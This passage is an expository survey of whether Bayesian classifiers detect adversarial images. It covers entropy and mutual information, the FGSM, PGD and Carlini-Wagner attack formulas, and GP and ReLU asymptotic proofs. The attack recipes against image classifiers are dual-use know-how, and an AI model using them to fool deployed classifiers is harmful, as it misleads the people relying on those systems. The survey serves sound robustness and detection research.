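# Predictive Entropy and Uncertainty as Signals of Adversarial Inputs: Do Bayesian Models Stay Uncertain off the Data Manifold?

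## What predictive entropy and log likelihood measure

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of probabilities, one for each class. Predictive entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across the classes, and log likelihood measures how much of it is on the correct class. Researchers use both numbers to study adversarial inputs, which are pictures or other data that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong.

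Researchers hope that Bayesian classifiers will be uncertain about adversarial inputs. A Bayesian classifier averages its predictions over many plausible parameter settings, while an ordinary classifier uses only one. If an altered picture is unlike anything in the training data, the different settings should give conflicting predictions, and the averaged probabilities should be nearly even. Entropy would then rise on adversarial inputs, and log likelihood would fall no lower than the score for giving every class equal probability. Most of the founding experiments date from 2017 and 2018 and use small images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs. Both datasets have ten classes.

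In a neural network the probabilities come from a last step, the softmax. The layers before it produce one unrestricted number per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the softmax turns them into

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The softmax outputs ten numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow the usual practice of treating these numbers as a probability distribution and choosing the class with the largest one as the network's label. But the softmax produces such a distribution for any input, including static and blank pages, and a logit that exceeds the other nine by 7 yields a probability of 99%. The formula does not ensure that the network is right 99% of the time when it assigns that probability.

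### Adversarial examples and three attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's label, and found a small one for every image and every network they tried. In one batch of photographs that the network AlexNet had classified correctly, changes a person can hardly see made it label every one an ostrich. Size alone doesn't explain why these changes cause errors. For one small MNIST network, adversarial changes averaging 0.065 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) produced errors on every image, while random noise more than four times as large produced errors on 4.3%.

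Networks also make these errors with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked an MNIST network, which misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. This makes uncertainty interesting because a user who looked only at the network's own probabilities would have had no warning.

The problem remains after a decade of work. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concludes what its title states, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines a standard CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no permitted change produces a wrong label. Nobody can try every permitted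 change, so in practice researchers estimate it from how often a set of strong attacks fails, and a better attack may lower the estimate.

Deciding which changes to an image are permitted requires a measure of their size. The most common measure, the $L_\infty$ distance, is the largest change to any single pixel, and the limit on it is called epsilon ($\epsilon$). The $L_2$ distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels change a little. A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack tries to produce any wrong label.

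The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the training loss for parameters $\theta$, image $x$ and true label $y$. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that does. Since $J$ is normally the negative log likelihood, FGSM lowers log likelihood by design and affects entropy only as a by-product.

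Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step many times with a smaller step size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The operator $\Pi$ moves the image back inside the permitted set $x+\mathcal S$ whenever a step leaves it, so that no pixel ends up more than $\epsilon$ from where it began. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat FGSM and PGD as two ways of searching for the permitted change with the highest loss, with FGSM the cruder of the two. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got nearly the same final loss every time, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Withstanding FGSM is therefore weak evidence of robustness if the model hasn't been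 tested against PGD.

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. It fixes the wrong answer and looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that produces it, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for class $i$, $t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants, and a search picks the constant $c$. The setting $\kappa$ controls how far the wrong class must beat the others. With $\kappa=0$, the value Carlini and Wagner use by default, the search has no reason to go on once the image has just crossed the boundary between two classes, and there the two classes nearly tie. A tie gives fairly high entropy on any model, Bayesian or not. So when a detector catches Carlini-Wagner images at $\kappa=0$, the stopping rule may deserve some of the credit, and a larger $\kappa$ makes for a fairer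 trial.

### The manifold hypothesis

An MNIST image whose 784 pixels are set at random looks like static. Images that look like digits make up a thin part of all possible pixel settings, usually called the data manifold. For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values, Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the photographs in any one class vary along roughly 10 or 20 independent directions, depending on the estimation method.

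Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, hypothesize that adversarial images lie off the data manifold, where the model makes "unconstrained extrapolations". Training constrains a network's outputs on and near the training images. Functions that fit those images equally well can give very different outputs elsewhere, so the output there depends on which function training happened to produce. An attacker who leaves the manifold can search among more or less arbitrary outputs for a useful one. If they are right, measuring an image's distance from the manifold would expose the attack. This distance is hard to measure directly, because pixel distance is a poor guide to how similar two images look and models of image density were difficult to scale, at least in 2018. Smith and Gal therefore propose model uncertainty as a proxy.

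Some recent evidence from vision-language models, which map images and text to internal vectors called embeddings, fits the hypothesis. *GeoDetect* (2026) shows that in a version of one such model, CLIP, the embeddings of attacked images shift towards directions that clean images rarely use. However, this evidence concerns embeddings rather than pixels, and the accompanying proof assumes that clean embeddings lie near a manifold.

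However, the hypothesis is false as a claim about all adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points from two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. The spheres were the data manifold, so they knew it exactly, and they still found adversarial points on it. In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) describe the experiment and accept that it refutes the idea that adversarial examples must lie where data are scarce.

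Goodfellow and colleagues had already explained adversarial examples without relying on the manifold hypothesis. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, $w^\top x$, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. An attacker who shifts each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large even when $\epsilon$ is tiny. With 784 pixels, average weights of 0.05 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the sum changes by 3.9; if it is a logit, the odds of that class against any other rise about fiftyfold. The two explanations can both hold, since the same shift may also move the input off the manifold, but the linear explanation doesn't require this.

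In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the distance from 100 CIFAR-10 test images to the nearest change of label, in subspaces built from up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly with the number of directions, so wrong labels lie close to the images throughout a large connected region. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit.

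Salvatore and colleagues started from random static and adjusted it until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. The resulting images vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions. Leaving the data manifold therefore does not by itself make an ordinary network less confident, so any drop in confidence there has to come from the averaging that a Bayesian model adds.

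### Bayesian models and their approximations

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, $\omega$. The Bayesian approach begins with a prior, a distribution over weights that ignores the data, and updates it on the training data $\mathcal D$. The result is the posterior $p(\omega\mid\mathcal D)$, which favours weight settings that fit the data well. To classify a new image, one averages the outputs over the posterior:

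$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,\omega)\,p(\omega\mid\mathcal D)\,d\omega\;\approx\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(y\mid x,\omega_t).$$

This average is the predictive distribution, and a network that predicts this way is a Bayesian neural network (BNN). Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a deep network, so every experiment on BNNs tests an approximation. The sum on the right approximates the integral by averaging the predictions of $T$ sampled weight settings.

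Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples those settings through a long chain of gradient-guided moves in weight space, and with enough steps the samples follow the true posterior. Gal and Smith call it the "gold standard". It also takes a great deal of computation, and in *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues put its practical limit at networks with a few hundred thousand weights.

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It picks a simple family of distributions and finds the member $q$ closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This measure heavily penalises $q$ for putting probability where the posterior has little, so $q$ tends to settle around one peak of the posterior, miss the others, and understate the uncertainty. MC dropout is the variant that needs the least computation. Dropout switches off random units of the network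 during training. If it is left on at test time, each pass uses a slightly different network, and the passes serve as samples. Smith and Gal used 20 passes per image in their experiments on photographs of cats and dogs.

Smith and Gal mapped the uncertainty of a dropout network on MNIST, using a second network that turns points on a plane into digit-like images. The map showed a shortcoming of dropout: it has holes, regions where the images are nonsense but the dropout network is still confident. An ensemble, which pools the predictions of several dropout networks trained from different starting points, filled some of these holes, presumably because its members settle around different peaks of the posterior. Smith and Gal add that an ensemble isn't guaranteed to match the true posterior. Goodfellow and colleagues had warned in 2014 that dropout and model averaging do little to reduce vulnerability,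 though they were referring to wrong labels, not uncertainty.

Defenders of Bayesian methods can therefore easily blame a bad result on the approximation rather than the Bayesian approach itself. This reply is weakest against results obtained with HMC, which is why a few experiments on very small networks are so influential in this literature.

A Gaussian process (GP) skips the weights and puts a distribution directly on functions. Its central ingredient is a kernel, a formula for how alike the outputs at two inputs should be. The popular RBF kernel,

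$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

gives 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length scale $\ell$. Training images far from a new input then have almost no say in the prediction there. The two families meet in a limiting case: a BNN with one hidden layer and Gaussian priors becomes a GP as the layer grows infinitely wide. GPs on raw pixels classify images poorly, and the cost of exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of training examples. Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, therefore put a GP, with a cheaper approximate fit, on top of a convolutional network and trained the two together. They call the hybrid a GPDNN. Its kernel compares the features that the network extracts, so "far from the training data" means far in feature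 space.

### Predictive entropy, expected entropy and mutual information

The predictive entropy of an input $x$ is the entropy of the predictive distribution:

$$H[p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)]=-\sum_{y}p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\,\ln p(y\mid x,\mathcal D).$$

Predictive entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. For ten classes, the maximum is $\ln 10\approx 2.30$.

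Predictive entropy can be high for two reasons. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which is ambiguity in the input itself. A handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 should get an even split between the two classes, however much data the model has seen. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. The posterior still contains many functions that fit the training set but disagree at this input. If adversarial images lie where the training data do little to constrain the model, epistemic uncertainty is the kind that should increase.

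To separate the two, one calculates the entropy of each posterior sample's own prediction and averages, which gives the expected entropy, and then subtracts:

$$\underbrace{I(\omega,y\mid x,\mathcal D)}_{\text{mutual information}}=\underbrace{H[p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)]}_{\text{predictive entropy}}-\underbrace{\mathbb E_{p(\omega\mid\mathcal D)}\big[H[p(y\mid x,\omega)]\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}}.$$

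The mutual information is how much we would expect to learn about the weights from the true label of $x$. If all the posterior samples give the same prediction, we would learn nothing from the label, even if that prediction is uncertain.

| Predictions of the two samples | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
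| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

Predictive entropy alone doesn't distinguish an ambiguous image from disagreement between samples. If both samples give an even split, the predictive entropy is 0.69 and comes from the ambiguity of the image. If each sample gives 99% probability to a different class, the average is still an even split and the predictive entropy is still 0.69, but nearly all of it comes from disagreement.

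Smith and Gal showed the difference between predictive entropy and mutual information with blended digits. They made some blends by averaging the pixels of two digits, which gives a double exposure unlike anything in MNIST. They made others by moving between the two digits in the internal space of an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and rebuilds them), which gives plausible handwriting of uncertain class. Predictive entropy rose midway between the digits in both kinds of blend, so an alarm based on it would also go off for ambiguous handwriting. Mutual information peaked on the double exposures and stayed roughly flat on the plausible digits.

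A defender should worry about the case where both samples put 99% on the same wrong class. The attack has then succeeded against the whole posterior, and neither measure shows it. Mutual information always lies between 0 and the predictive entropy, so an attack that drives the entropy to 0 also drives the mutual information to 0. Smith and Gal point out that standard attacks already tend to lower the entropy, because pushing a wrong class towards probability 1 leaves less probability for the others.

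### Log likelihood and the two uniform lines

The log likelihood of a prediction is the log of the probability it gives to the true class $y^*$:

$$\mathrm{LL}(x,y^*)=\ln p(y^*\mid x,\mathcal D).$$

The log likelihood is at most 0 and has no lower limit. Assigning the true class a probability of 0.99 scores −0.01, a probability of 0.01 scores −4.61, and 0.0001 scores −9.21. A model that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 scores $\ln 0.1\approx-2.30$ on every input.

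On a ten-class problem, a completely uncertain model has an entropy of 2.30 and a log likelihood of −2.30. Bradshaw and colleagues drew these values as dotted lines on their plots of entropy and log likelihood against perturbation size. Log likelihood well below its line indicates confident error, because a model can do much worse than blind guessing only by being confident in a wrong answer.

A low log likelihood on a single image shows only that the model gave the correct class little probability. A model that gives the correct class 1% and splits the other 99% evenly among nine wrong ones scores −4.61, yet its entropy is 2.23, close to the maximum. Both numbers are needed to tell whether the model settled on a wrong answer or only excluded the right one. Published curves also show averages over many images, which a minority can dominate. If a model gives the correct class 99% on three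 images out of four and 0.01% on the fourth, its average log likelihood is −2.31, almost exactly the score of a blind guess, although it labels 75% of the images correctly and is confident in every prediction.

Log likelihood also requires the true label. Experimenters have this label, so they can use log likelihood to evaluate a model on attacked images. Once the classifier is deployed, the true label is unknown, so only entropy and mutual information, which depend on just the model and the input, can be used to detect attacks.

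### From a score to a detector

We can use an uncertainty score to detect attacks by flagging every input that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless inputs flagged, over all thresholds. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a lower value means the model tends to be more certain on adversarial inputs than on harmless ones.

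The AUC depends on which inputs count as harmless and which count as attacks. Smith and Gal included images with random noise among the harmless ones, so that a detector could not score well merely by flagging degraded images. They also computed the AUC with and without the attacks that failed to change the label. Including failed attacks can make the AUC misleadingly high or low, because the model still classifies those perturbed images correctly.

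Selective accuracy measures the same ability from the user's side, as the accuracy on the inputs that remain after the system declines to answer the most uncertain ones. If a model classifies 100 clean images correctly and 100 adversarial images incorrectly, its accuracy starts at 50%. If uncertainty ranks every adversarial image above every clean one, rejecting half the inputs raises accuracy to 100%. A useless ranking leaves it at 50% however many inputs the system rejects, and a reversed ranking lowers it to 0%. Feng and colleagues average this accuracy over many thresholds. In their set-up the average cannot fall below 12.5%, so a score in the teens is close to the worst possible.

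Three questions are easy to confuse here: whether the model still labels a perturbed input correctly, whether its uncertainty rises on perturbed inputs, and whether it rises enough to distinguish them from clean ones.

A model can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. If a model keeps the correct label under attack, its entropy may not rise, which is not a defect because the model has nothing to be uncertain about. Entropy can also rise to 2.30 as the perturbation grows and still be of little use, if the label changed at a much smaller perturbation, when entropy had barely risen. A plot of entropy against perturbation size reveals this gap only if accuracy is plotted too.

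Uncertainty can rise on adversarial inputs without giving a working detector, which is easy to miss because averages hide it. For example, entropy might average 0.1 on clean digits and 0.5 on perturbed ones, while one clean digit in ten is a scrawl with entropy of 0.8 and the other clean digits are close to zero. Any threshold low enough to catch a typical perturbed digit would then also reject a tenth of the clean ones. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the detector would raise about a hundred false alarms for each attack it catches.

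## Predictions far from the training data: what the mathematics says

A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel always becomes uncertain far from its training data, whereas an ordinary neural network usually becomes more confident there. Both results have short proofs. Bayesian neural networks fall somewhere between the two, depending on their architecture and prior. These results concern inputs far from the data, often in the limit of infinite distance, so they don't settle whether a small adversarial perturbation moves an image far enough for these effects to appear.

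### Why a Gaussian process returns to uniform

A GP classifier gives each class a latent function, which assigns every input a score much like a logit. The easiest case to work through is regression, where the training data are noisy measurements of a single latent function $f$. Take training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, measured values $\mathbf y$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a prior mean of zero. At a new input $x_*$ the posterior over $f(x_*)$ is a normal distribution with mean and variance

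$$m(x_*)=\mathbf k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf y,\qquad v(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-\mathbf k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf k_*.$$

The matrix $K$ holds the kernel values between pairs of training inputs, and the vector $\mathbf k_*$ holds those between $x_*$ and each training input.

Moving $x_*$ changes only $\mathbf k_*$, because the RBF kernel gives $k(x_*,x_*)=1$ everywhere. As $x_*$ moves away from all the training inputs, every entry of $\mathbf k_*$ falls towards zero. The training data then stop affecting the prediction, so the mean returns to the prior mean of 0 and the variance rises to the prior variance of 1.

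With ten classes, the same thing happens to ten latent functions. If they share one prior, their scores at a distant input have identical distributions, so each class gets a probability of 1/10. Entropy is then 2.30 and log likelihood is −2.30, whatever the true class is. If one class had a higher prior mean, the model would favour that class at distant inputs.

A binary example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose there is one training point, labelled +1, with a length scale of 1, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. If $d$ is the distance from the training point and $k=e^{-d^2/2}$, the formulas reduce to $m=k/1.01$ and $v=1-k^2/1.01$. The probit function $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, turns a latent value into a probability, and averaging it over the posterior gives

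$$p(y=+1\mid x_*)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right).$$

| Distance | Kernel value | Latent mean | Latent variance | Probability of +1 | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Three length scales from the data, the model is guessing. (The probability at the training point itself is only 0.84 because the regression fits a latent value of 1 there, and $\Phi(1)$ is 0.84.)

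Far from the data, predictive entropy reaches its maximum of 0.69 whatever the prior variance is, but mutual information depends on the prior variance. With a prior variance of 1, a single posterior sample is equally likely to give a distant input any probability between 0 and 1. The expected entropy is 0.50, which leaves a mutual information of 0.19. With a larger prior variance, each sample would be more confident and the samples would disagree more. Bradshaw and colleagues' GPDNN gives all but a small share of the probability to the class with the highest latent score. Each sample is therefore nearly certain, and almost all of the entropy far from the data comes from disagreement between samples.

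A real dataset has thousands of training points, and their small influences could add up. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, bound the total for RBF networks, whose logits are weighted sums of kernels $e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2}$ centred on the training points. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training point, and add up the differences between two classes' weights, taking $A$ as the largest such total for any pair of classes. All $K$ class probabilities lie within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ once

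$$r^2\ \ge\ \frac1\gamma\,\ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\varepsilon)}\right).$$

The required distance depends on the weights only through a logarithm. For ten classes, a length scale of 1 and a tolerance of one percentage point, it is 3.7 when $A=100$ and 4.8 when $A=10{,}000$. However, RBF networks are poor classifiers. Bradshaw and colleagues report that Goodfellow and colleagues thought shallow RBF networks were immune to adversarial examples but bad at generalising, and had trouble training deeper ones.

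*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows that a uniform prediction is the safest one far from the training data. It treats prediction as a game in which the model chooses its probabilities and an opponent then chooses the true labels outside the training domain to make the model's score as bad as possible. If the score is log likelihood, the opponent picks the class with the lowest probability. With $K$ classes, that probability is at most $1/K$, so the worst-case score is at best $-\ln K$, and only a uniform prediction achieves it. This result assumes that nothing is known about labels outside the domain. The assumption fits poorly when people still read an altered 7 as a 7, because a confident "7" would then be a better prediction than a uniform one.

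*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives another explanation of why the RBF kernel works. The posterior variance equals a constant minus a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training points. Such a sum is also a standard way to estimate data density, so variance is low where data are plentiful and high where they are scarce. D'Angelo and Henning expect the density estimate to get much worse as the number of input dimensions grows, which is a problem for any RBF kernel applied directly to pixels.

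### Why ReLU networks become confident

Most image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Hein and colleagues prove that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as you multiply almost any input $x$ by a larger and larger number $\alpha$.

The proof starts from the fact that each unit is either on or off. Once we know which units are on, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A finite network has finitely many on-off patterns, and each pattern that occurs corresponds to a convex region of input space with flat sides.

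Now follow the ray of points $\alpha x$ outwards from the origin. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't enter it again, and there are only finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\, v_k^\top x+a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ no longer change. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest slope $v_k^\top x$. Its lead over another class $l$ is $\alpha(v_{k^*}-v_l)^\top x$ plus a constant, which grows without limit. The confidence is

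$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\ne k^*}e^{-\alpha (v_{k^*}-v_l)^\top x\,+\,a_l-a_{k^*}}}\ \longrightarrow\ 1.$$

The exceptions are rays on which two classes tie for the largest slope. These rays take up no volume in input space unless two classes have exactly the same $v_k$ in some region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

Suppose the leading class's logit lead over each of nine other classes grows by 0.7 for every unit of $\alpha$, and the constants are zero. Its probability is 18% at $\alpha=1$, 99% at $\alpha=10$ and over 99.999% at $\alpha=20$, though the input has not become more typical of the class. Liu and colleagues note that an ordinary classifier's confidence depends on an input's distance from the decision boundaries, not its distance from the training data. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence that divides all logits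 by a constant, slows the growth of the lead but doesn't stop it.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and a ray soon leaves the valid range. Hein and colleagues tested networks in practice by scaling up images of random noise until a network gave 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for an MNIST network, 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 28.1 for a network trained on photographs of house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixels outside the valid range. After those pixels were moved back into range, the networks still gave over 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images. So the overconfidence also occurs on valid images that look nothing like the training data.

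They also tried to fix the problem during training by penalising confidence on noise images, including the image with the highest confidence that an attack could find within 0.3 per pixel of each one. On attacked noise, the mean confidence of the CIFAR-10 network fell from 100% to 11%, while its accuracy on real images stayed about the same. But it was still a ReLU network, and scaling noise by a median factor of 45 raised its confidence to 99.9%. The benefit was also smaller for adversarial photographs, which lie close to real ones. Mean confidence on these was 63%, and the AUC for telling them from clean photographs was 0.51, an improvement on the ordinary network's 0.03.

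### What a Bayesian last layer guarantees

Averaging over weights keeps the confidence below 1 far from the data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove this for classifiers with two classes and a normal distribution over the weights. A binary network needs only one logit, whose sign decides the class. If the logit at some input has mean $m$ and variance $v$ under the weight distribution, the averaged probability is approximately

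$$p(y=1\mid x)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Variance in the denominator pulls the probability towards one half.

On the last stretch of a ray, each sampled logit is a straight line in $\alpha$. Write $a$ for the mean slope and $s$ for the standard deviation of the slope, and ignore the constants. The mean is $\alpha a$ and the variance is $\alpha^2s^2$, so both the numerator and the denominator grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and

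$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha a}{\sqrt{1+\pi\alpha^2s^2/8}}\right)\ \longrightarrow\ \sigma\!\left(\frac{a}{s\sqrt{\pi/8}}\right).$$

The limit depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $s$. The confidence approaches 69% when the ratio is 0.5 and 96% when it is 2.

Very far from the training data, each sampled network assigns one class a probability of nearly 1, so the average probability approaches the share of samples whose slope is positive. (For a ratio of 2, the exact share is 98%, which shows the size of the error in the approximation.) The model is uncertain only if the slope is positive in some samples and negative in others, and moving further away does not make that split more even.

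Kristiadi and colleagues show that a distribution over only the last layer's weights is enough. If these weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the confidence far from the data is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)/8}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction in which the distribution is narrowest. The bound is below 1 whenever this variance is positive, but if the distribution is narrow the bound could be 0.999, which is little help to anyone.

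The Laplace approximation produces such a distribution with little computation and no retraining. It places a normal distribution around the trained weights and makes it wide in directions where the posterior falls off slowly. Under the approximation described earlier, this doesn't move the decision boundary. The theorem holds for any normal distribution with some spread in every direction, even one that isn't a posterior, so the limit on confidence comes from the spread and not from Bayes' rule. The width of the prior can then be tuned. A wider prior lowers confidence far from the data, but also on the training data and ordinary test images.

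To get all the way to uniform, the variance has to grow faster than $\alpha^2$. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace the shortfall to the finite number of ReLU features. In one dimension, a feature that switches on at position $c$ has the value $x-c$ beyond it, and an independent random weight on that feature adds variance proportional to $(x-c)^2$. Finitely many such terms add up to something quadratic. If the features instead switch on at evenly spaced positions for ever, moving outwards keeps adding new ones, and in the limit of fine spacing the total is proportional to

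$$\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc=\frac{x^3}{3}.$$

With cubic variance, the ratio inside the logistic function shrinks like $\alpha/\alpha^{3/2}=1/\sqrt\alpha$, so the probability goes to one half. The same paper proves that for any number of classes $C$, the probability of each class goes to $1/C$. The method adds a GP with this kernel to an already trained network. The GP adds negligible variance near the centre of the data and doesn't change the mean prediction.

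Kristiadi and colleagues confirmed the limit by scaling up test images from four datasets. With the Bayesian last layer alone, confidence stayed above uniform on all four, with the largest gap on MNIST, and the extension closed the gap. We can infer little from a guarantee at infinity about the distances at which a detector has to work, and the gains in detecting unfamiliar images at ordinary distances were uneven. At a 95% true positive rate, the false positive rate fell from 24.8% to 3.9% on MNIST, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% on CIFAR-10. Tuning the method on noise images as well lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 24.2%. To get these gains, they had to apply the new kernel to the network's hidden layers, because on pixels alone it has almost no effect near the data.

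### The prior and the architecture decide

An exact Bayesian posterior can be certain about out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, though researchers often assume it would be uncertain. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose the prior allows only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ everywhere, and the data come from $g$. Enough data will rule out $h$, and exact inference then makes the model certain of $g$ at every input, including inputs nothing like the data. The model can stay uncertain far from the data only if the prior contains functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere.

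Neural network priors may not meet this condition, even though the networks can represent a great many functions. Henning and colleagues tested this without approximate inference by using infinitely wide networks, which are GPs whose posterior for regression can be calculated exactly. On a small two-dimensional dataset, the RBF kernel gave low uncertainty around the data and high uncertainty elsewhere, but the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network gave uncertainty that didn't follow the data. They then ran HMC on networks of ordinary width and got much the same pattern, so the approximation couldn't explain the result.

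The ReLU kernel lacks both properties that the RBF derivation relied on, since its prior variance isn't constant and its value isn't a function of the distance between two inputs. In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants added at each unit), doubling the input doubles the output, and every function in the prior satisfies $f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x)$ for $\alpha>0$. The posterior probability that the logit is positive is therefore the same at a training image as at ten or a thousand times that image. One training point determines the prediction along an entire ray, whereas with an RBF kernel its influence fades after a few length scales. Infinite width doesn't fix this, because the prior variance of the usual infinitely wide ReLU network still grows only quadratically with the scale of the input.

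D'Angelo and Henning repeated the exercise with pairs of MNIST digits and 1,000 training images per pair. An infinitely wide ReLU network was much more uncertain on the most uncertain test digit than on the least uncertain picture of clothing. This comparison shows that the uncertainty ranges for digits and clothing overlap, but not how often a detector would make mistakes.

Replacing the ReLU with a cosine gives a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and in D'Angelo and Henning's two-dimensional example the uncertainty again followed the data. The prior over weights also matters. When they ran HMC on a single network with two prior variances, both versions fitted the data well but had very different uncertainty away from it. You therefore can't use accuracy on ordinary test data to decide which prior to trust elsewhere.

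They also argue that good generalization and high uncertainty far from the data can conflict. In their example, the data follow a repeating wave. A prior that assumes periodic functions roughly halved the test error compared with an RBF kernel (0.014 against 0.029, though both figures varied a lot). It also made the model confident well outside the range of the data, because the model had learned how the pattern continues.

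These results don't show that BNNs are bad at detection in general. Henning and colleagues worked mainly with low-dimensional problems and claim only that exact inference doesn't guarantee good detection. Some later evidence is more favourable. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained on at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and found that Bayesian detection scores outperformed the corresponding non-Bayesian ones. More functions fit a small training set than a large one, so averaging over them could plausibly help in this setting.

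### Missing uncertainty between clusters

Approximate inference can also remove uncertainty that the exact posterior would have. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) studies inputs between two well-separated clusters of training data. It considers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two popular approximations: MC dropout and mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight an independent normal distribution.

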